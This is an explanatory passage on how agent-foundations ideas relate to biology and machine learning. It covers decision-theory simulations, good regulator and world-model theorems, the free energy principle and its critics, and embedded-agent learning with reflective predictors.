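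### Topper's contests between decision theories

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) tested FDT in simulated populations of agents that played games and reproduced according to their scores. Topper left out EDT, citing its problems and unpopularity, so the simulations mainly compared FDT with CDT.

The first game was a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators got 7 points each, two defectors got 4 each, and a lone defector got 10 while its partner got 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, FDT agents and defectors, which represented CDT agents. Before each game, an agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated when the signal identified another FDT agent, because the two would probably reach the same decision. Otherwise, they defected.

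In the first generation, the expected scores were 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. In every generation, 1% of the agents reproduced, 1% died and 0.1% changed type at random. FDT agents came to dominate. They did so even when defectors began with about 90% of the population, but only because of the random changes in type. When the signal was right only 60% of the time, FDT agents always defected and had no advantage, but an accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to win.

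This looks like what biologists call a greenbeard effect, in which a gene gives its carriers a recognisable trait and makes them treat other carriers differently. Wilson describes a harmful case in red fire ants, whose workers kill queens that lack a particular gene variant. An obvious threat to Topper's cooperators is a mimic, a defector that sends the FDT signal. In a population of only FDT agents, a mimic would get 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points per game, while the FDT agents would get only 6.7 from one another. Mimics would therefore spread, at least until there were enough of them for FDT agents to stop trusting the signal. Topper's model leaves out mimics, which matters more than the exact payoffs.

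The contest also doesn't show that selection favours FDT as a way of reasoning. An agent that simply cooperated with anyone who appeared to be of its own type would earn the same points without reasoning about decision procedures. EDT agents should also have cooperated with one another, since each would treat its own decision as evidence about the other's.

In Topper's second game, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. A predictor fills the larger box only if it expects the agent to leave the smaller one when it sees both full. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents average 1,100. FDT took over so quickly that starting with a population of only CDT agents made no difference after 200 generations. With random prizes and accuracies, FDT dominated in three of six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate or the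 prizes are too close in size, FDT also recommends taking both boxes, and the theories tie. The outcome follows directly from how the predictor awards the prizes, so a causal decision theorist who thinks Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality would have no reason to change position.

In the last game, everyone tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, between 0 and 100. One group guesses at random, and the CDT and FDT agents know the mix of types. In the first round, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper made the CDT agents ignore one another when predicting the average, and admits that this version of CDT is perhaps rather shallow. CDT only tells an agent to treat other people's guesses as unaffected by its own, so a CDT agent could still predict those guesses correctly. If the CDT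 agents had done so, both groups would have guessed 20 in the first round and neither would have had an advantage.

Topper thinks the model may describe people, since their faces and manner partly reveal their intentions, and that this may be why humans evolved norms of honour and trustworthiness. That is plausible, but Topper chose how accurate the signals were, so the simulations can't show how well human ancestors could read each other's intentions or whether this affected their evolution.

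### Who borrowed from whom

Hamilton published the rule in 1964, a year before Jeffrey's book set out the theory that Skyrms later used to derive it. Philosophers of biology and decision theory then did much to connect the two subjects. Okasha led a project on evolution, cooperation and rationality with Ken Binmore from 2008 to 2011, and another on Darwinism and rational choice from 2011 to 2016. *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, by the biologists Lehmann and Rousset (2014), examined when an individual can count as an agent that maximises its fitness. None of this work came from alignment researchers. Topper cites Yudkowsky and Soares but not Hamilton, Skyrms or Okasha. Some ideas have since passed from the study of biology to alignment. For example, the AI Alignment Forum lists Nora Ammann's summary of Okasha's 2023 paper on concepts of agency in biology.

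Decision theory has given biology useful concepts and at least one theorem. Okasha and Martens prove that, in their model, the equilibria of rational players match the outcomes of selection, and a biologist can check whether a real population meets the assumptions. But the theorem draws on game theory and Grafen's work in biology, so it isn't a result of agent foundations research. FDT did come from agent foundations, but so far it has given biology only a concept. Topper's simulations illustrate that concept under chosen conditions, and no biologist has used it to make a new prediction that observations later confirmed.

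The closest thing to a new prediction comes from economics. Robson and Larry Samuelson suggest that people fear epidemics and air accidents more than bad driving or a poor diet because risks outside a person's control tend to strike everyone at once, as in the lottery that type A loses. Birch thinks the idea is worth testing, but first wants evidence about how often animals can influence which kind of risk they face, and which they choose when they can.

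## Theorems about internal models, applied to organisms

Researchers in several fields have tried to prove that anything that copes well enough with its surroundings must have a model of them. If such a proof held for living things, biologists could infer that a bacterium or a brain has such a model just from how well it copes.

### Conant and Ashby's theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the best-known attempt to apply a theorem about internal models to organisms. Conant and Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, and concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. They hoped this would be the basis of a "theoretical neurology". Engineers who understand pumps can judge how well a heart works, and they wanted scientists to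 be able to judge brains in the same way.

Their proof involves three variables. A system, such as the weather, varies at random. A regulator, such as a thermostat, detects the state of the system and acts. Together they determine an outcome, such as the temperature of a room. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, if it minimises the outcome's entropy.

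If three kinds of weather are equally likely, and a thermostat responds correctly to two of them but flips a coin over the third, the room is at the right temperature five times in six. This leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, while a thermostat that always took the right action would leave none. In general, if a regulator mixes two actions in the same state and they lead to different outcomes, it can make the outcome more predictable by always taking the action whose outcome is more common overall. Mixing two actions that lead to the same outcome doesn't make it less predictable, but Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessary complexity. The best and simplest regulator therefore always responds to the same state in the same way.

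The theorem establishes only this, and by a "model" Conant and Ashby mean only a fixed response to each state. Harwood (2024) points out in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the response can even be the same for every state. If a room stays at 20°C without heating or cooling, a thermostat that never does anything counts as a model, though nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth wrote that the paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system perfectly, which no organism does.

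Predictability is also a poor measure of success. Harwood repeats another writer's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that could not always keep them clean might get the most predictable outcome by doing nothing. Another commenter replied that "regulator" here only means something that keeps an outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed more. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but an organism's temperature must be survivable as well as steady.

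### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth's repair adds a delay between seeing and acting. For example, an animal might explore a valley in the morning and be hungry, thirsty or hunted by the afternoon. If it could only be hungry, it would only need to remember where the food was. Since it doesn't know which of these will happen, it has to remember anything that might affect what it should do.

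Wentworth proves that, under four conditions, the information a regulator stores is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the states of the system, given what the regulator saw. The regulator must act optimally, receive its information in at least two stages, and store as little as it can between them. Any difference in those probabilities must also change the best action in at least one of the tasks that might come later.

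This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. It also suggests that animals facing more varied tasks should retain more about their surroundings, which biologists could look for. In a classic 1930 experiment that fits this idea, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it. When food appeared on the eleventh day, the rats soon did as well as others that had found food there all along, so they had apparently learned the layout before they had any use for it. But the experiment came some ninety years before the theorem, so the theorem didn't predict the result. Wentworth's proof also covers only the exact case, whereas real animals make mistakes and nobody has shown that they store only the minimum.

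### A theorem for embodied agents

Researchers in artificial life build robots and simulations that behave like living things, and many of these do their tasks with no apparent model. For example, Valentino Braitenberg described vehicles that steer towards a lamp because wires connect their light sensors directly to their wheels. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of Conant and Ashby's claim that covers such cases by changing what it means to have a model.

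In their set-up, the agent's internal state determines its action at each step. The action changes the environment, the agent receives a sensation, and the sensation changes the agent's internal state. An observer chooses which combinations of agent and environment states count as success, and these form the "good set". Success can depend on the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or on the agent itself, such as its body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if there is a "regulating set", a non-empty collection of good combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.

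Consider a thermostat whose goal is to keep a room between 19 and 22°C. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 22 and on when it falls to 19, and otherwise leaves it alone. The regulating set has six combinations:

| Heater | Temperatures in the regulating set | What happens next |
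|---|---|---|
| On | 19, 20, 21 | the room warms by a degree; at 22 the heater goes off |
| Off | 20, 21, 22 | the room cools by a degree; at 19 the heater comes on |

Each combination leads to another of the six, so the room stays in the right range forever. Virgo and colleagues then reinterpret the regulating set *R* as a list of beliefs. If the agent is in state *x*, the observer credits it with believing that the environment is in one of the states

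$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in R\,\}$$

So while the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19, 20 or 21. This belief also changes in a reasonable way. If the heater runs for one more step and the temperature doesn't reach 22, someone who started with the same belief would conclude that the temperature was now 20 or 21. The thermostat's belief is still 19, 20 or 21, because the heater is still on. This is less precise than it could be but still true, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

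According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. The proof matches properties of the regulating set to properties of these beliefs. The beliefs update consistently if and only if the agent and environment never leave the set. If the set isn't empty, the agent has at least one state in which its beliefs don't contradict themselves. Because every combination in the set is good, everything the agent believes possible is compatible with its goal.

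The same method works for a simplified bacterium that moves along a line one step at a time. The bacterium keeps going if the sugar concentration rises and turns round if the concentration falls. Once it reaches the point with the most sugar, it never strays more than one step away. Before each move, an observer can credit it with the belief that this point is either where it is now or one step ahead.

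A real *E. coli* is harder to fit into this scheme, because it gets noisy readings and tumbles in random directions. The theorem covers only systems that don't involve chance, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend it to probabilities. The cell will probably stay near the sugar, but an unlucky series of tumbles could carry it well away, so there may be no small region that it is certain never to leave.

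The theorem is general, but the observer supplies much of the model. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. An observer who thought the thermostat's goal was to keep the room between 10 and 30°C would be equally right, and could attribute much vaguer beliefs to it. Even a doorstop has a model in this sense, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

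This deals with the apparent counterexamples from artificial life, since Braitenberg's vehicles can have nearly trivial models. But a biologist would learn little about a particular organism from the theorem. To apply it, the biologist must already know that the organism and its environment will stay in the regulating set, and the beliefs are then a restatement of that knowledge.

### Beliefs and goals for any system

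Virgo and colleagues' theorem is part of a research programme on as-if agency, which means describing a system as having beliefs and goals because its behaviour fits that description. The programme is inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo turn part of this idea into mathematics. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs.

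They start with an observer who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs but knows nothing about its insides. The observer imagines an environment for the system and a signal that marks success, which the system may be unable to see. If the system's behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once, the observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants that success. The imagined environment can be completely different from the real one.

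Every system passes this test for some imagined environment, because an observer can always choose one in which success doesn't depend on what the system does, so that every behaviour is optimal. A stricter test requires the system's actual behaviour to be the only optimal one for some environment and goal. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system can pass this test exactly when its behaviour involves no chance. A system that acts at random is mixing several fixed behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal, each of those behaviours is optimal too. For a system that never acts at random, the observer can choose an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour guarantees failure.

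In this framework, nobody can tell an agent from a non-agent by behaviour alone. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out an important part of Dennett's view, that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. Their framework can't yet rank one set of beliefs above another. Biology might supply some of the missing constraints, such as Okasha's test for unity of purpose, because an organism's evolutionary history can rule out many of the goals that fit its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with its having particular beliefs and goals.

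The framework leads to an unexpected result about how attributed beliefs change. Suppose an agent has made an attempt that had a 90% chance of success, but it can't see the result. Action A would bring a second success if the attempt succeeded, while only action B would bring a first success if it failed. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, even though A is nine times as likely to work, so it behaves as if it had learned that it failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the beliefs it attributes to an optimal agent this way, by applying Bayes' rule both to what the agent senses and to the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded.

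This can break down for agents with limited memory. A driver who needs the second exit on a motorway, but can't remember whether the first has gone by, will fail by always leaving at an exit or by never leaving. Taking each exit with a probability of one half works a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. Random behaviour can be the only optimal choice for such an agent, and the usual rule for updating its beliefs no longer applies. This may be relevant to a cell that has very little memory and tumbles at random.

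### World models recovered from behaviour

The word "model" means something different in each of these results, and its meaning varies in AI research too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for video generators, simulators and several other things. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state.

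Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have such a model. In their set-up, the world has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can see its state completely and get from any state to any other. The agent doesn't act at random. It can take on any goal made up of at most *n* steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who knows only how the agent would act can then estimate any transition probability *P* with an error of at most

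$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half, a perfect agent that can handle goals of 51 steps gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. An agent that does half as well as possible gives an estimate within 0.14. An estimate within 0.01 would require a perfect agent that can handle goals of 5,001 steps.

The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever delivers food 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to estimate that rate from an ideal rat's choices, without watching the lever. The experimenter offers the rat two goals for its next ten presses: get food at most *r* times, or get food more than *r* times. The rat's first move commits it to one of them. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" succeeds 65% of the time, so the rat chooses that. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" succeeds 62% of the time, so the rat switches. The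 switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. A less competent rat might switch a little too early or too late, which is why the error grows with δ.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

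This model has to match the real world, unlike the beliefs an observer attributes to a thermostat, which makes the theorem much more informative. An important exception is an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its action. It needs no world model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to produce that result. The theorem also requires success at many different goals. *E. coli* pursues very few, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a detailed world model inside it.

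Richens and colleagues nevertheless suggest a lesson for biology. Scientists have proposed that abilities such as imagination and understanding others evolved because of particular pressures, such as complex social life or unreliable food. Richens and colleagues argue that simple navigation tasks might be enough. If an animal had to get them right the first time, perhaps because failure could be fatal, it would need a world model, which could then support the other abilities. But an animal can't reach any other state after death, so a world with fatal mistakes doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Someone would have to prove a version that allows for irreversible mistakes.

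*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the other conditions. The agent may act at random and may see only part of the world, provided that its success rate is more than half the best possible. This brings the theorem closer to real animals. Oddly, though, the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can achieve such a goal without knowing it. If every state does look the same, the agent can do no better after its first choice than wander at random, since it has unlimited time.

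Cifuentes points out that the conclusion fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and might also fail if speed matters. Both conditions apply to an animal looking for food.

| Result | What counts as a model | Main conditions | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | a fixed response to each state | perfect view of the system; no needless randomness | cybernetics |
| Wentworth | stored information equivalent to probabilities | optimal action; minimal storage; varied later tasks | agent foundations |
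| Virgo and colleagues | beliefs an observer can attribute | no chance; success never lapses | artificial life |
| McGregor and colleagues | an imagined environment and goal | none, if trivial cases count | artificial life and cognitive science |
| Richens and colleagues | accurate transition probabilities | many long goals; no irreversible states | machine learning |

The most widely applicable theorems give the least information about a system's internal model. Virgo and colleagues' result covers almost any deterministic system that keeps itself within bounds, but the model may be trivial. Richens and colleagues' result guarantees an accurate model only under conditions that organisms don't meet.

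The fields also overlap more than the table shows. Cifuentes works at Dovetail, Altair's agent foundations group, and Harwood wrote the explanation of Conant and Ashby on a fellowship with Altair. The fellowship also produced *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which covers regulators with imperfect knowledge. McGregor and colleagues had support from PIBBSS, which brings researchers on natural and social systems into AI safety, and from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague. Richens and colleagues hope their method will make AI agents' plans easier to check, and they cite Wentworth's criticism of Conant and Ashby. Agent foundations has contributed proofs, criticism and money to this subject, though none of these proofs is specifically about living things.

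### The free energy principle

Neuroscience has produced a more ambitious theory. The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s, describes organisms as minimising surprise. A sensation is surprising in this sense if it is improbable for that kind of organism, as being out of water is for a fish. An organism can't calculate its surprise directly, because that would mean considering every possible cause of a sensation. Friston proposed that it minimises a related quantity called free energy:

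$$F = -\log p(s) + D_{KL}\big[\,q(h)\,\|\,p(h \mid s)\,\big]$$

The first term is the surprise of the sensation *s*. The second measures how far the organism's belief *q* about the hidden cause *h* is from the belief that Bayes' rule would give. The second term is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

Suppose a lizard expects to be in the sun 90% of the time. It feels warm 90% of the time when it is in the sun and 10% of the time when it is in the shade. It should therefore feel cold 18% of the time, so feeling cold has a surprise of about 2.5 bits. If the lizard feels cold but still believes it is 90% likely to be in the sun, its free energy is about 3 bits. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is in the sun is 50%, and adopting that belief reduces free energy to 2.5 bits. To reduce it further, the lizard has to act. If it moves until it feels warm and updates its belief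 again, free energy falls to about 0.3 bits, so perception and action both serve to reduce free energy.

Surprise averaged over a long time is the entropy that Conant and Ashby wanted regulators to minimise, so the theory faces a similar objection. A lizard that expected to be cold could minimise surprise by staying in the shade until it died. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group, explains the usual answer in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Evolution is supposed to have fixed some expectations, such as a normal body temperature, so the animal can't get used to being cold and has to change its situation. People then learn more detailed expectations, such as wearing a sweater outdoors in cool weather, and these also work like goals.

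According to Kulveit, neuroscientists mostly accept that brains constantly predict their sensory inputs, but the claim that the same process also produces action, called active inference, is more controversial. Friston and others apply the same principle to all living things and ground it in physics. Kulveit is unsure whether this goes too far, but would like to see something like a physics of intelligent systems and thinks it would help alignment. Kulveit also thinks alignment researchers have reinvented several ideas from active inference under other names.

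### Markov blankets and their critics

The widest version of the theory relies on a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once someone knows the state of the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside:

$$P[\text{in}, \text{out} \mid \text{blanket}] = P[\text{in} \mid \text{blanket}]\,P[\text{out} \mid \text{blanket}]$$

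The Markov blanket condition has the same form as the mediation condition for natural latents. A cell's blanket might include the receptors that sense its surroundings and the parts that act on them. Friston argued that if a system has such a blanket and keeps returning to the same range of states, its inside will appear to infer what is happening outside.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found several problems with this argument. Different papers had defined the blanket in ways that weren't equivalent. Important steps relied on a form of the system's equations of motion that is correct only under unstated assumptions. Biehl and colleagues gave counterexamples to the original central result. They also showed that when the result does hold, the supposed belief must equal the true conditional probability of the outside states.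 They concluded that Friston had not sufficiently justified calling this inference, but they did not claim that the general idea was worthless.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied the same year, in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They treated the criticisms as aimed at an early formulation, and discussed which kinds of coupling between inside and outside are compatible with a blanket and when the inference is exact or only approximate. That answers some of the technical complaints, but it then matters more which systems the principle covers. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, checked the conditions in simple linear systems and found that they held only in a narrow range of cases, which lacked an asymmetry between perception and action that is normal in living things.

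In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue on philosophical grounds that the mathematics of Markov blankets doesn't establish a physical boundary between an organism and its environment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for working with statistical models, in which they show which variables someone can ignore. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets", and call the supposed physical boundaries "Friston blankets".

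A row of dominoes shows the problem. Once we know whether the third domino fell, learning whether the second fell gives no more information about the fourth. The third is a blanket between the second and the fourth, but nobody would say that the fourth perceives the second through it.

In a reply, *The empire strikes back*, Maxwell Ramstead questioned the distinction between the two kinds of blanket and appealed to instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools and need not be literal descriptions. Instrumentalism makes the principle easier to defend but moves it closer to the as-if approach, in which the observer supplies the beliefs. But McGregor and colleagues note that work on the free energy principle usually looks for a single privileged set of beliefs connected to the system's actual or typical surroundings, while they consider every set that fits.

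López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, raise a related objection from theoretical biology. Pendulums, candles and power grids may fit the same kind of statistical description as organisms. In their view, an organism differs from these systems because it continually rebuilds the structures that keep it going, including its boundary. The mathematics of free energy can't by itself identify which systems do this. The good regulator theorems have the same limitation, since a thermostat and a cell can both meet their conditions.

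Martin Biehl and Manuel Baltieri, who each co-wrote one of the two main critiques, both helped develop one of the alternatives, the theorem for embodied agents. Virgo and colleagues presented that theorem at an artificial life conference in October 2025. They say it came partly from trying to remove some of the free energy principle's technical assumptions, but they don't know whether the theorem and the principle are related in any exact way.

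### A prediction tested on living neurons

Conant and Ashby hoped that their theorem would predict "modes of brain operation that the experimenter could seek". An experiment inspired by the free energy principle comes close to this. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) grew networks of rat brain cells in dishes and stimulated them with electrical signals generated from a mixture of two hidden sources. With repeated stimulation, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other, as if the network were inferring the causes of its inputs.

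Isomura and colleagues fitted a model to the neurons' early responses and used the free-energy principle to predict how the connections between them would change. The later changes reduced free energy, as predicted. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the separation of the two sources, an effect the researchers could model as a change in the network's prior beliefs.

This quantitative prediction about living tissue was largely successful, but it doesn't confirm the general claim about everything with a Markov blanket. Isomura and colleagues had to assume a particular model of how neurons respond and change their connections to get a prediction at all. That model is mathematically equivalent to a network that learns by a version of Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. A neuroscientist who had never heard of free energy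 could have used the same equations, so the experiment can't show whether describing the cells as having beliefs adds anything to describing how their connections change. The prediction also came from neuroscience and used nothing from agent foundations.

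## Embedded agency in research on multi-agent learning

The clearest transfer from agent foundations so far has been to machine learning. In November 2025, a Google team used the idea of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about to study how AI systems should learn alongside other learners. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else. The team hopes such work will lead to AI that can coordinate with people and other AIs, or negotiate on someone's behalf. That makes it capability research, though it is also relevant to people who worry about conflict between AIs.

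### Why ordinary learners go wrong

Reinforcement learning mostly repeats whatever led to reward before, which suits an environment whose rules stay fixed. But if other agents are learning too, an agent's data reflect how those agents behaved before they changed.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an agent's opponents have cooperated in 80% of past games, defecting has averaged 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 points and cooperating has averaged 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the agent learns to defect. Its opponents learn the same thing from their own records, and soon everyone is getting 1 point a game, though nothing in the past data indicated that this would happen.

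An agent could avoid this by predicting how the others will change. Some earlier algorithms estimate how an agent's actions will affect what its opponents learn. But they often assume that the opponents aren't making the same kind of estimate, which is false whenever two such agents meet. Without that assumption, an agent has to predict an opponent that is predicting it, and so on without end.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that part of the problem is that the standard theory treats an agent as separate from its environment, as the man in Demski and Garrabrant's example is separate from the video game he plays. If other agents are forming beliefs about an agent, it needs a model of itself to predict them well.

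### Predicting one's own actions

An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment. The Google team's agent has hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which gives probabilities for what the agent itself will do as well as for what it will observe. The agent repeats three steps:

1. For each possible action, it works out what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward.
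2. It observes the result.
3. It updates its beliefs on both the result and its own action.

The unusual part is the update on its own action. If *w*(*u*) is the agent's current belief in universe *u*, and *u*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in that universe, then after taking *a* its belief becomes

$$w(u \mid a) = \frac{w(u)\,u(a)}{\sum_{v} w(v)\,v(a)}$$

After an agent acts, it gives more weight to universes in which it was likely to take that action. If other agents tend to behave in a certain way in those universes, the agent learns something about them from its own choice.

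Suppose an agent is 60% sure that it and its opponent both run a program that cooperates, and 40% sure that they both run one that defects. An ordinary agent would treat the opponent's 60% chance of cooperating as fixed, so it would expect 1.8 points from cooperating and 3.4 from defecting, and it would defect. The Google agent reasons that if it defects, it must be in the universe where both defect and it gets 1 point. If it cooperates, it must be in the universe where both cooperate and it gets 3 points, so it cooperates.

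This is EDT applied to a series of decisions. Meulemans and colleagues chose it over CDT because it allows this kind of cooperation, and because today's large AI models also estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent the effect of an intervention. Although their work is a major use of embedded agency in machine learning, it leaves out FDT, the decision theory that came out of MIRI. They found FDT hard to formalize for a series of decisions and not closely related to current models.

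Conditional expectations are undefined for an action that has probability zero, a problem Demski and Garrabrant illustrated with the $5 and $10 bills. The Google team solves this by requiring the agent to give every possible history some probability. The agent meets this requirement if the universes it considers possible include one in which everything happens at random. It then has a definite expectation for the bill it won't take, though that expectation may be wrong.

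The full agent plans infinitely far ahead. A version that needs less computation looks one step ahead and uses its model of its own behaviour to estimate the rest. As it learns to predict its own one-step improvements, its estimates start to include them, so looking one step ahead becomes as good as looking two steps ahead, and then further. DeepMind's MuZero works in a similar way. But the proof that this process ends in full planning requires a condition that doesn't hold under Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Under that prior, the agent has to deliberately lengthen its planning horizon over time.

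### How alike two agents have to be

An agent is rarely certain that its opponent will do as it does. Let *q* be the probability that the opponent makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. With the payoffs above, the agent expects:

$$\text{cooperate: } 3q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$$

Cooperating is better when 3*q* is more than 5 − 4*q*, which happens when *q* is above 5/7 (about 71%). At 80%, the agent expects 2.4 points from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so it cooperates. At 60%, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so it defects.

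Two agents might be this similar because they have a common origin, like copies of one AI model or animals that share genes, or because they have found the same solution to the same problem. They can also discover the similarity as they play. Meulemans and colleagues show how, using two identical agents that don't know they are identical. In their game, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation doesn't affect their choices.

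Suppose each agent starts out 10% sure that the other is its copy, and thinks that a stranger who has defected in every round so far has a 50% chance of defecting again. With these payoffs, cooperating is better once the probability that the other is a copy passes 50%, so both defect at first. Copies always make the same move and strangers often don't, so each matching move raises that probability. It reaches 47% after three rounds and 64% after four, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

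The result depends on the agents' starting beliefs. If each agent thought that 20% of strangers would go on defecting forever, a long run of mutual defection would be weaker evidence that the other agent was a copy. To stop defecting, the agents would then need to start out at least 17% sure that they were facing a copy, and at 10% they would defect for good.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses justifies a high prior probability that two agents are identical, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones. They also prove that under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings are always linked to some degree. But neither point shows that the probability of identical agents should be high. Any particular pair of different agents is less probable than a pair of copies, but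 there are vastly more such pairs, and the total probability of each case depends partly on the programming language used to describe the agents.

### The grain of truth problem

An agent can learn to predict its opponents reliably only if its hypotheses include the truth about them, a condition the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a grain of truth. In 1993 they proved that Bayesian players who meet this condition in a repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

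The condition is very hard to meet when every player is reasoning about the others. Suppose two people will play the first prisoner's dilemma ten times, and each thinks the other will either always defect or play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. One best reply to tit-for-tat is to play tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect in the last. That strategy isn't on either player's list. If they add it, the best reply to it is to cooperate for eight rounds and defect in the last two, which isn't on the list either. Each addition can change what the other player will do, so the players need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best replies to the strategies in it.

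AIXI fails this test because it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. Its hypotheses are roughly the environments that a computer program could simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI.

The earlier solution used imaginary devices called reflective oracles. Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, and colleagues proved in 2015 that they can exist without contradiction. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then do the opposite of the oracle's answer. A definite yes or no would be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and the contradiction disappears.

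Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a class of environments that includes agents reasoning about that same class, which gave AIXI-like agents their grain of truth. They also showed that a program can approximate some of these oracles, with guesses that converge to the right values. Wyeth and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result for Self-AIXI, a variant that also predicts its own policy. In both cases the agent learns nothing about other agents from its own action, because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues extended the method to agents that link these two sets of beliefs.

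### The Reflective Universal Inductor

The Google team also devised an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which predicts by averaging the forecasts of a very large class of programs that can query it. For example, a program can check whether the inductor gives the next bit more than a 50% chance of being 1. Each further query can halve the range of possible probabilities, so ten queries are enough to find the probability to within about 0.001.

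The predictor's forecasts depend on what the programs do, and the programs act on its forecasts. Despite this circularity, Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one set of forecasts is consistent with its own effects, though they don't know whether there is only one. An agent that uses the predictor never has to work through "I think that you think that I think", because the forecast already takes everyone's predictions into account.

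| | Reflective oracle | Reflective Universal Inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can ask about | the output of any program | the predictor's own forecasts |
| Programs that run forever without an answer | the oracle may treat them as giving any answer | they add nothing to the forecast |
| Agents' starting beliefs | can differ | must be the same |
| How far ahead agents can plan | without limit | a limited number of steps |

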